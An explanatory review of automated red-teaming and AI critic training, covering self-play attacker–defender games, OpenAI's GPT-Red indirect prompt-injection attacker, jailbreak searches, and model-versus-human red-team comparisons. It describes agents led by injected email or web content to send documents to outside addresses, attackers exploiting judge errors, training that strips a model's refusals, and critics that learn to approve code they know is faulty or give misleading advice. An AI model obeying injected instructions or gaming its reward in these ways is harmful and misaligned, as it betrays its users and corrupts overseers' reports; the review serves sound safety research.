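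Suppose that each reward is worth 1 point and that half of the requests are harmful. A defender that refuses everything gets 2 points for a harmful request. For a harmless request, it gets 1 point for a harmless reply but loses 1 for refusing needlessly, so it averages 1 point across all requests. A defender that can tell the requests apart gets 2 points every time. Without harmless requests, the defender would have no incentive to learn the difference, so the attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless when it rewrites them.

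Liu and colleagues prove a result about a simplified version of this game, in which the judge gives each exchange a score that is negative for an unsafe reply and zero for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible attack. This is because the defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some attack produced a reply with a negative score, the attacker could do better by always using that attack, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

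This is a reason to train both the attacker and the defender, since an attacker trained against a fixed target, or a defender trained against a fixed list of attacks, does not tend to reach such an equilibrium. The proof does not guarantee that a real model will be safe. The researchers acknowledge that training may never reach the equilibrium, and "safe" in the proof means only that the judge scores the reply at zero or above.

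The experiments covered five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those from training an attacker against a fixed defender, where the attacks had narrowed to a few themes such as disinformation campaigns. In the best case, self-play cut the attack success rate by 95% for a model that had already had safety training. Training only on these rewards could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, but mixing in examples of good answers the model had written earlier could limit the damage.

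### GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red. The attacker trained against a varied set of defenders, presumably so that it would not just learn the quirks of one. It specializes in prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into what a model reads. Indirect prompt injection hides the instructions in outside material, such as a web page or an email that an agent opens while working for a user.

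Each training scenario has a threat model, which defines what the attacker controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red might control the body of an email, a banner on a web page, part of a file or the output of a tool. For example, it might control an email and succeed only if the agent sends a certain document to an outside address. If the agent just mentions the strange instruction in its summary of the inbox, the attack has failed. GPT-Red earns a reward only when its attack succeeds under these rules. Without them, a judge would have to decide afterwards whether the agent's odd behaviour was serious enough to count, and GPT-Red would learn to produce whatever the judge accepted.

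The defenders earn their reward for both resisting the attack and completing their assigned task. Without the task requirement, an agent could learn to resist instructions in emails by never opening any, which would make it useless for managing an inbox. The harmless requests in Liu and colleagues' game serve the same purpose as this requirement.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement of GPT-Red how much computing power it used to train the model, but it gave a figure for a related effort. Its automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years.

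The finished attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios unlike those it had trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, as it had used earlier, weaker versions for each release since GPT-5.3.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which was GPT-5.5 according to The Hacker News (2026). A sixfold drop could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would have very different consequences for someone who lets an agent handle payments. The two models also differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so OpenAI would have to train a copy of GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks to isolate their effect.

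More direct evidence comes from a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large gain in resistance would be hard to explain if the training had not included attacks of this kind. Even at a success rate below 10%, though, an attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed.

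A model can also become harder to attack by becoming less useful. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and designed tasks to check whether it refused legitimate requests. It found no loss of normal abilities and concluded that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions rather than simply refusing more. These were the right tests to run, but the announcement doesn't include the scores, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss the tests would have detected.

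### Attacking for a goal it has never seen

All of these methods need a judge during training, and most judges detect only familiar harms such as insults or sexual content. When companies give models new tools, the models fail in new ways before anyone has built a classifier for those failures. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Nvidia to train an attacker that can work from a plain description of a new goal.

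A large general model reads the description and writes specific examples of the goal, possible ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging whether a reply achieves the goal. The examples and disguises become instructions for a much smaller attacker model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters). The attacker writes an attack, the target replies, and another model applies the rubric to the reply.

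The reward has three levels. Output that contains no readable attack gets the lowest reward, a readable attack that fails gets slightly more, and a successful one gets much more. The middle level lets the attacker learn to write readable attacks before any of them succeed. Without it, every failed attempt would get the same reward, whether or not it contained a readable attack.

The researchers trained the attackers on 36,220 instructions and held some goals out of training. They judged attacks on these new goals with the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained attackers did better than the original Qwen3-8B on both the new goals and the familiar ones. Training never rewarded the attackers for passing garak's detectors, so they can't have improved by learning those detectors' particular mistakes. This makes the improvement more convincing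 than one measured by the judge used in training.

### Wandering off the task

An attacker that receives a goal doesn't necessarily pursue it. In Beutel and colleagues' tests on unsafe replies, the reward for success averaged the score from a narrow test for the assigned goal with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of unsafe text. The attackers learned to raise the Moderation API score and largely ignored the assigned goal.

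If an attacker's reward is the average of two scores, one for getting an unsafe reply and one for getting the reply it was asked for, it can do better by ignoring its assigned goal. Suppose it can get some unsafe reply every time but never the one it was asked for. Its reward is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. If it instead pursues the assigned goal and gets full marks on both tests one time in three, and nothing otherwise, its average reward is only 0.33. Multiplying the two scores would make the second strategy better, since the first would get no reward, but attackers also learn poorly when nearly all of their rewards are close to zero.

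The problem didn't occur with prompt injections, where the narrow test was the only measure of success. There, the attackers rewarded for novelty of style succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and their attacks were almost as diverse. Liu and colleagues' reward for preserving the nature of a request is another way to keep an attacker on its task.

### When the judges disagree

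The same drift shows how much a success rate can depend on the judge. The attacker trained only for success succeeded in 96% of attempts by the Moderation API's standard and in none by the narrow tests. For the attackers with a novelty reward covering both topic and style, the figures were 86% and 3%. Neither set of figures is wrong, because the two judges applied different standards, but a report that gave only the Moderation API figures would badly mislead readers about what the attackers could do on request.

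Judges also make plain errors. Perez and colleagues noticed that their classifier marked the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. They traced this to its training conversations, in which a person trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so the classifier had learned that opening lines are more likely to be offensive. When they put a "Hello" before each question, so that the question no longer opened the conversation, the number marked as offensive fell by the same factor.

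Reinforcement learning makes such errors more harmful, because it rewards the attacker for them. If 10 of an untrained attacker's first 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge recognizes all 10 but also wrongly passes 2% of the failures, it will reward 10 real successes and about 20 false ones. About two thirds of the rewards then go to failed attacks, and training makes the attacker produce more like them. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem, since an attacker can score well by finding weaknesses in the judge rather than in the target. They had some anecdotal evidence that narrower tests help. A person could also detect the problem by checking a sample of the successes, but this brings back some of the slow human work that the attacker was supposed to replace.

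### Keeping the attacker locked up

OpenAI trained GPT-Red as a separate attacker model, so it can make its products more resistant to attacks while withholding GPT-Red and its attacking skill from criminals. Liu and colleagues' method trains the same model to attack and defend, so anyone who releases the defender also releases the attacker.

Padmakumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn a small model that anyone can download into an effective attacker, even though the model had already had safety training. A refusal contains no attack, so it earns the lowest reward, and the model learns to refuse less often. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training because they had found that the attacker might otherwise refuse to take part.

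Training a model to attack others doesn't remove a separate classifier that monitors its output. When Anvil sessions ran with the attacking model's own safeguards on, up to 97% failed, and 智东西 reports that 85% ended at the first request. Outside researchers who want to test safeguards this way therefore need special permission from the company whose model they use as the attacker.

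## How is a model trained to criticise code and reasoning?

To train a critic, developers need a way to decide whether its comments are right, and training methods differ mainly in how they do this. OpenAI at first had people write criticisms for a model to imitate, and later planted bugs in code so that raters would know what a good criticism should mention. Some newer methods reward the critic when a program confirms a fault the critic reported, when a final answer is correct, or when an agent completes its task.

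### Copying people's criticisms

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues collected more than 6,000 questions about short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text. People wrote criticisms of a model's summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned a model to write both summaries and criticisms. They also trained it to identify whether a summary had any flaw and whether a criticism was valid and helpful. The model learned only by imitating people's examples, without reinforcement learning.

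The researchers then asked reviewers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some reviewers also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. These reviewers listed about 50% more flaws. Reviewers working alone found at least one flaw in 54% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 78% for those who had help.

Reviewers may list more criticisms with a model's help simply because they accept whatever it suggests. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. Help barely reduced the precision of their criticisms, as the people who wrote these summaries judged 73% valid without help and 71% with it.

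The task was fairly easy, though, taking a person ten minutes at most, and the researchers had told reviewers to read only as much of the text as they needed. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and a more patient reader would probably have found some of them. The model's criticisms were also much less helpful than human-written ones.

### What a model detects and what it says

A model may be able to detect that a summary is flawed without being able to describe the flaw. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both summaries and a person picked the one with the less serious valid criticism. If the first method picks better summaries, the model can detect flaws that its criticisms don't describe.

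This was true for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the opposite was true for addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about as large in big models as in small ones, so the researchers had no reason to expect it to close as models grew. They point out that some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws, since a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often bad and rate a new summary poorly without having found anything wrong with it.

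McAleese and colleagues found many cases of the reverse in code. They trained a separate model to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where this detector was most confidently wrong, their critic still found the bug about 54% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict is evidently a poor measure of what a model could point out.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for cases where models correct errors without saying so. They inserted a slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. On school maths problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 carried the slip through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the slip openly in fewer than 6%. The pattern persisted when the researchers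 hid the original question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, corrected the slip openly in 43% of cases.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activity between runs with a silent correction and ordinary runs. When they added the average difference to a model's activity as it worked, the model got better at identifying mistakes. This may be a way to get more criticism from a model without training it.

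However, the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the school problems, and gave the right answer anyway on only 1.9%. This is probably because planted mistakes are in steps the model would normally get right, whereas it makes its own mistakes on steps that are too hard for it. Tests with planted mistakes can therefore make a model look more self-critical than it is in normal use.

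### Planting bugs

OpenAI trained its code critic, CriticGPT, on people's preferences between code reviews instead of training it to imitate reviews. This is difficult because raters often disagree about which of two reviews is better. They may also be unable to check an obscure claim or notice a bug that both reviews missed. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more when they knew of a specific bug that a good review should mention.

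They therefore paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the code, and was supposed to make the bug subtle enough that the critic missed it at least once in three tries.

The same contractor then compared four reviews of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

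Critics trained without planted bugs, only on comparisons of unaltered code, did far worse in automated tests, even at finding naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreements among the raters produced a worse reward model.

### Choosing how much to report

Longer reviews catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms, so OpenAI wanted a way to adjust the balance without retraining the critic. CriticGPT's reviews quote passages from the code and comment on each one. A procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search makes the critic start another quotation even if it would otherwise have stopped.

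The critic first writes four versions of its review, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of these in four ways, the reward model again picks the best two, and so on until there have been four rounds. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 reviews. The program picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that the developers choose. Suppose a review with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If λ is 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the program picks the short review. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the long one. The reward model's score limits padding, because a worthless comment should lower it.

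This lets developers choose a balance but doesn't show which is best. OpenAI wanted the reviews to help people rate ChatGPT's answers, so that it could train better versions of ChatGPT on the ratings. To find the best λ, it would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They instead assumed that helping people catch more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong if critics consistently bias the ratings.

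### How well the code critic worked

Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. Their main weakness was that they made fewer comments, and some did not know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the critic, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers and not to the best programmers.

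Ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt also caught more planted bugs than the contractors, so special training was not the only reason for the critic's success. But CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same base model, and raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews of natural bugs, again in 63% of comparisons. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT on planted bugs. This is better evidence that special training helps than any available for attackers, although it comes from models that are now more than two years old.

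The critic also found faults in ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI ran it on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

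The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that the critic objected to. If it objected to half of the "flawless" answers, the share of all "flawless" answers with a confirmed problem would be 12%. Reviewers who have just read a criticism may also be more likely to find fault. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI was using to train its chatbot.

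In another test, contractors started from the critic's review and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. These joint reviews covered about as many of the serious problems as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviews by contractors working alone. Raters preferred the joint reviews to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons, no better than the 63% for the critic alone.

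CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, and the researchers did not test it on bugs spread over many lines or files. They tried an early version on harder material, giving contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. The critic's comments made no significant difference. OpenAI had sampled many solutions to get each pair but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution, so the critic might have done better with more computation.

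### Planted bugs and natural bugs

The planted bugs were more serious than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT learned to focus on bugs of this kind and left out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. Until the researchers added the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because ChatGPT had received more training overall. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

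McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant more natural bugs. Researchers have since done this, mainly to give coding agents bugs to practise repairing, but the bugs could also be used to train critics. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real bug fixes by training a model to produce the change that brings the bug back when given the corrected file. In one version, the model describes the change in words and a second model carries it out. The second model gets the description as an ordinary editing instruction, with no mention of a bug, so that what it has learned about typical bugs has less influence on the edit.

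*BugPilot* (2025) collects bugs that an agent introduces by accident. The agent tries to add a feature to existing software, and the researchers keep the result if it breaks something that used to work. These bugs were harder for three models than bugs that an agent had introduced on purpose. They should also be more realistic, since many real bugs arise in the same way.

Neither method samples all natural bugs. Reversed fixes include only bugs that somebody noticed and repaired, and *BugPilot* includes only bugs that make a test fail. A critic trained on either might still miss the bugs that people and tests miss, which are the bugs it would be most useful for catching.

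Critics can be tested on bugs from real projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) assembled 1,800 code-review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two large industrial ones. The best reviewing agent ran on Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model. Within its first five comments, it caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the code was accepted, and 64.2% of those that people found only later.

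The second figure is better evidence of what a critic can add, because the people responsible for the code had already missed those bugs. Agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of a program. Both figures measure only recall, and many of the five comments could be false alarms. Still, a general model not specially trained as a critic now finds most of the natural bugs in a test far more realistic than anything OpenAI used in 2024. This weakens the case for special training, at least for finding bugs in code.

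### Letting a program check the claim

A program can check some criticisms of code without a human judge. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a critic reads a short Python function and either declares it correct or gives an input on which it should fail. A program then runs the function and a correct reference version on that input. If the results differ, the critic has found a real bug. The researchers made 7,358 buggy functions by changing one thing in a correct solution, such as swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one.

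The critic receives a reward of r for an input that exposes a real bug and 0 for one that doesn't. It receives 0.3 for calling a function correct, whether or not it is. Half of the functions in the training set are correct, because a critic trained only on buggy ones would learn to call everything buggy. Before training, the model called 62% of buggy functions and 29% of correct ones buggy. With equal numbers of each, its precision was 62/(62 + 29), or 68%.

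Under this reward, an invented bug earns nothing, but the critic can sometimes earn more by not reporting a real one. Suppose r is 1 and the critic is certain that a function has a bug, but can find an input that exposes it only one time in five. Trying earns it 0.2 on average, while declaring the function correct earns it 0.3. Training would teach it to approve a function it knows is faulty. Developers could lower the reward for "correct", but then the critic would have less to lose by guessing at bugs in sound code. Training can thus cause the gap between what a model detects and what it reports.

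This kind of check also needs a correct version of the program and a fault that shows up in its output. *CIVER* (2026) edits the code to test whether a criticism points to a real defect. A verifier model scores the code, and is trained so that its score changes a lot when an edit repairs the alleged defect and very little when an edit is unrelated. In matched pairs of defective and repaired code, the verifier told the two apart with 77% accuracy. That is accurate enough to help sort a list of criticisms, but a critic trained on the verifier's scores would get many misleading rewards.

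### Rewarding the right answer

In mathematics, developers can reward a critic when the final answer is correct, which is usually easy to check. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) do this in *MADA-RL*, a method for small models. Several models called generators answer a problem, then a critic reads their answers and writes a new one. It is a critic only in a loose sense, because it doesn't have to report what was wrong with the generators' answers.

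Pulici and colleagues want critics to correct mistakes instead of copying answers that are already right. A critic earns 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a smaller adjustment for length. They subtract twice the share of generators that got the problem right. Without the length adjustment, the critic's net reward is as follows.

| Share of generators that were right | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
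|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Half | 1 | −1 |
| All | 0 | −2 |

A correct critic earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points when a quarter of the generators were right, and 0 points when all of them were. The quarter is only an illustration, since the experiments used three generators. A critic that changes a unanimous correct answer to a wrong one loses 2 points.

Being right earns 2 points more than being wrong in every row, even though the rewards appear to give a much stronger incentive to correct mistakes than to copy. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, subtracting a number that the model can't influence doesn't change the average direction of training. The subtraction changes the reward for every possible answer by the same amount, and because the probabilities of all the answers must still add up to one, its effects cancel out. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents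 from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a similar subtraction, but adds that it can still matter in practice, because it can make training less noisy and because real training methods limit the size of each update.

The results fit this analysis. Across five sets of maths problems, the full system answered 41.9% correctly on average, compared with 39.9% for the original model in the same arrangement of generators and critics. Critics trained with a standard reward instead of the special subtraction did 0.8 points worse, which is small enough to be chance. Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often the critics corrected the generators. Their trained critics did so on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested, but the original model did so on 18.5% with no training as a critic. The experiment is good evidence that a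 second look at other models' answers helps, but only weak evidence for this way of training the critic.

### Judging the steps as well as the answer

An answer can be right even though the reasoning behind it is wrong, and a single error can invalidate a long argument that is otherwise sound. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a critic of individual steps. One model, the reasoner, works through a maths problem. A second, the discriminator, evaluates whether each short passage of the reasoning is sound. The reasoner receives one reward for a correct final answer and another equal to the share of its passages that the discriminator approves. The discriminator trains at the same time, so that it can learn to detect subtler errors as the reasoner improves.

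Results on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a difficult American school maths competition, show what each part adds to a 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

| How the reasoner was trained | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0% |
| Rewarded for correct final answers only | 56.3% |
| With an off-the-shelf model as critic too | 56.7% |
| With a critic fine-tuned to judge short passages | 58.6% |
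| With that critic also learning during training | 61.3% |

The total gain is 7.3 points, or about two more of the competition's 30 problems solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no critic, accounts for 2.3 of those points. An off-the-shelf critic added almost nothing, while a trained one added 5 points. In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 53.7%, though some of that gain may also have come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

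These figures measure how well the reasoner solves problems, so they are only indirect evidence that the discriminator is good at finding faults. During the joint training, the discriminator has no labels showing which passages are actually faulty, so it learns from two substitutes.

The discriminator earns the first reward when its verdicts on the passages agree with the correctness of the final answer. Suppose a solution has ten passages, only the seventh contains an error, and the final answer is wrong. The discriminator gets the most reward for rejecting all ten, including the nine sound ones. If a faulty argument happens to reach the right answer, the discriminator gets the most reward for approving every passage. Liu, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is noisy.

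The second reward is for distinguishing the reasoner's passages from passages in a set of reference solutions. If D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a passage being from the reference set, its reward is ln D when the passage is and ln(1 − D) when it isn't. When D is 0.9, the reward is about −0.1 if the passage is from the reference set and −2.3 if it isn't. This works as a test of soundness if the reference solutions differ from the reasoner's mainly by being better. But the discriminator can also earn the reward by recognising a style, and the researchers used the same reward to make a reasoner imitate the style of Google's Gemini. Before this training, human experts could tell the two models' reasoning apart 82% of the time, and afterwards only 56%.

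Using both rewards worked better than using either alone, probably because they fail in different ways. The same experiments suggest that a reasoner can benefit from criticism that is often wrong, as long as it is right more often than chance. A person who reads the verdicts one at a time can still be misled by the wrong ones.

### Rewarding advice that works

Polezhaev and colleagues train a critic, Caddie, to advise an agent in the middle of a task. They reward the critic if the agent goes on to succeed, without checking whether the criticism is right. During training, they stop the agent at a random step and have the critic write 16 different pieces of advice. The agent continues from that step once with each of them. They then update the critic, but not the agent, to make the advice that led to success more likely.

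They tested the critic on questions that require an agent to combine facts from several passages. The agent answered 21.6% of the questions correctly without a critic, 23.3% with an untrained copy of the critic, and 46.9% with the trained one. A much larger model, Kimi K3, raised the figure only to 29.1% when prompted to act as the critic. Because the untrained copy had the same instructions and the same number of chances to comment, this comparison isolates the effect of special training much better than the tests available for attackers.

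The trained critic also helped agents it had never worked with. It raised Kimi K3's own success rate from 38.6% to 51.0%, although Kimi K3 is far larger than the critic. The benefit was less reliable on other tasks. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a small set of passages, a critic trained for that setting improved two of the three new agents by less than a point each. On a set of web research questions, a critic trained on the small sets of passages lowered a strong agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

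This method sometimes rewards useless advice because the agent may succeed anyway. If an agent would succeed 40% of the time without help, about six of 16 useless comments will earn a reward. The other ten or so will not, so luck mostly cancels out over many examples, though it slows training. When the researchers judged each piece of advice by five continuations instead of one, the final results were similar.

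False advice that reliably helps is a more serious problem. An agent that tends to stop too early may do better after criticism that its evidence is weak, even when the evidence is fine. The critic would then learn to make that criticism whether or not it was true. Polezhaev and colleagues found that a small agent gained most from advice to search for something specific, while a larger one gained most from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. Such advice helps an agent by compensating for its habits, but it may mislead a person who reads it as an assessment of the agent's work.

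The critic can also stop criticising and instead supply solutions for the agent to copy. When the researchers tried the method on step-by-step maths problems, this began after a few hundred training steps. This earns more reward, because general advice might lead to success 70% of the time, whereas a correct solution that the agent always copies leads to success every time. Supplying solutions is harder in tasks that require new outside information, but even on the web research questions, some of the critic's advice gave the agent the answer to submit.

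*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains a small critic to give a coding agent only high-level advice on how to proceed, leaving the agent to work out the details. This limit matters even more when a person has to decide whether to trust an answer, because a critic that has learned to supply solutions gives that person a second answer to check without offering a reason to doubt the first.

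## How do model red teams compare with human ones?

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans still routinely outperformed automated attacks, which were slow, expensive and hard to tune. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had beaten human red-teamers by a wide margin, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic reported a similar result for Anvil. Models are probably now better than most human red-teamers at getting past a known safeguard to reach a specified goal. It is hard to tell how much better, because each company ran the comparison on its own models, and the human and model attackers rarely worked under the same conditions.

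Nasr and colleagues found that both people and automated attacks could break published defences. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests, with methods adapted to each one. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario, whereas a fixed list of older attacks broke none. Against two of the defences, an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the contestants produced 265 and 178 successful attacks. A percentage can't be compared with a count, so these results don't show whether the people or the automated search did better.

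### GPT-Red in a copy of the arena

OpenAI based its comparison on a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario an agent was doing an ordinary job, and the contestant wrote part of a file, web page or message that the agent would read. In most scenarios the contestant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action without revealing it in the final reply to the user. A program checked the action and a model scored the reply. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, which real attackers seldom do, but they had only one turn to cause it.

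OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of this arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, all new to it, and people succeeded in 13%. The human figure is lower than the original contest's results suggest. Dziemian and colleagues report that contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), the lowest share for any model, so they should have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have used only some of the scenarios, or rerun the contestants' attacks in its copy, where some would have failed. (When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.) If people had succeeded in 35% of scenarios, GPT-Red would still be well ahead, but by much less.

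GPT-5.1 also received the fewest attempts of any model, and Gray Swan added it only for the second of the two main rounds. Contestants saw the models under random names, switched between them as they liked, and varied widely in skill. This matters because OpenAI counts broken scenarios, which favours whoever makes more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 50 attempts at every scenario would break about 22% of them, and 1,000 would break about 99%. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts or hours for either side.

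The result is also limited because GPT-Red was tested on only one target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red learned from how GPT models respond, and GPT-5.1 came out before OpenAI began to train its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Success against GPT-5.1 may not carry over to another company's model. In Gray Swan's contest, none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Testing GPT-Red on the most resistant model in the contest would therefore have been more informative than testing it on GPT-5.1.

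### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Anthropic compared Anvil with participants in its bug bounties between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The participants tried to get answers to eight questions that the company's biological weapons classifiers are supposed to block. With three generations of classifiers, that made 24 pairings of a question and a classifier. Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied it in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours.

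智东西 reports that human participants in one of these bounties spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks searching for jailbreaks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average at the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more requests.

The times are hard to compare directly because the 430 hours are the total working time of everyone who took part, while Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many Claude sessions work in parallel. If 50 sessions ran for 24 hours, they would use 1,200 session-hours. A company that has a few days to test a model before its release cares mostly about elapsed time, and Anvil is much faster by that measure. Whether it is also cheaper depends on the cost of computing.

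The 24 pairings are also weaker evidence than 24 independent tests, because the same eight questions recur with each classifier and a method that beats one generation may well beat the next. Even so, two equally good sides would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

A bigger concern is that Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards, and also judged how severe the results were. In a post about the safeguards on its Fable models, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. Another judge might rank a vague answer to a very dangerous question above a complete answer to a milder one, which could turn some of the 23 wins into losses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* points out that nobody outside the company has validated the result, and that it covers a narrow set of challenges.

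### Counting requests

Anthropic also tested a different safeguard, which is meant to stop outsiders from extracting the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or roughly 235 times as many.

A first success is a single event, and its timing depends heavily on luck. Suppose every request has the same independent chance of working. Two equally good attackers would then produce a gap this large in Anvil's favour only about one time in 236, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But the two numbers are also consistent, within the usual margin of error, with Anvil's requests being only six times as likely to succeed.

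Requests are also an odd unit for measuring human effort. The experts took a little over 27 hours to find their first leak, sending about one request per second. They must have used scripts to send requests automatically, so the comparison was between Claude and people with scripts. Scripts make it easy to send thousands of nearly identical requests, whereas Anvil may reason at length before each one.

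The number of tasks Anvil succeeded on is better evidence. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. Over the whole exercise, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil about 132,000. Anvil succeeded on more tasks than the experts, but its worst leaks were about as severe as theirs.

### Nine breaks that didn't count

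Anthropic also hired outside experts to test its cybersecurity safeguards. The experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of six tasks and four versions of the target, and reported breaking 11. Anthropic reviewed the records and rejected nine of these because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a break only if the protected model carries out every step itself.

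Under the strict definition, the experts' success rate fell from 11 in 22 (50%) to 2 in 22 (9%) for the same work. Anvil broke all 24 combinations under that definition, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each, so its success rate was higher than the experts' under either definition.

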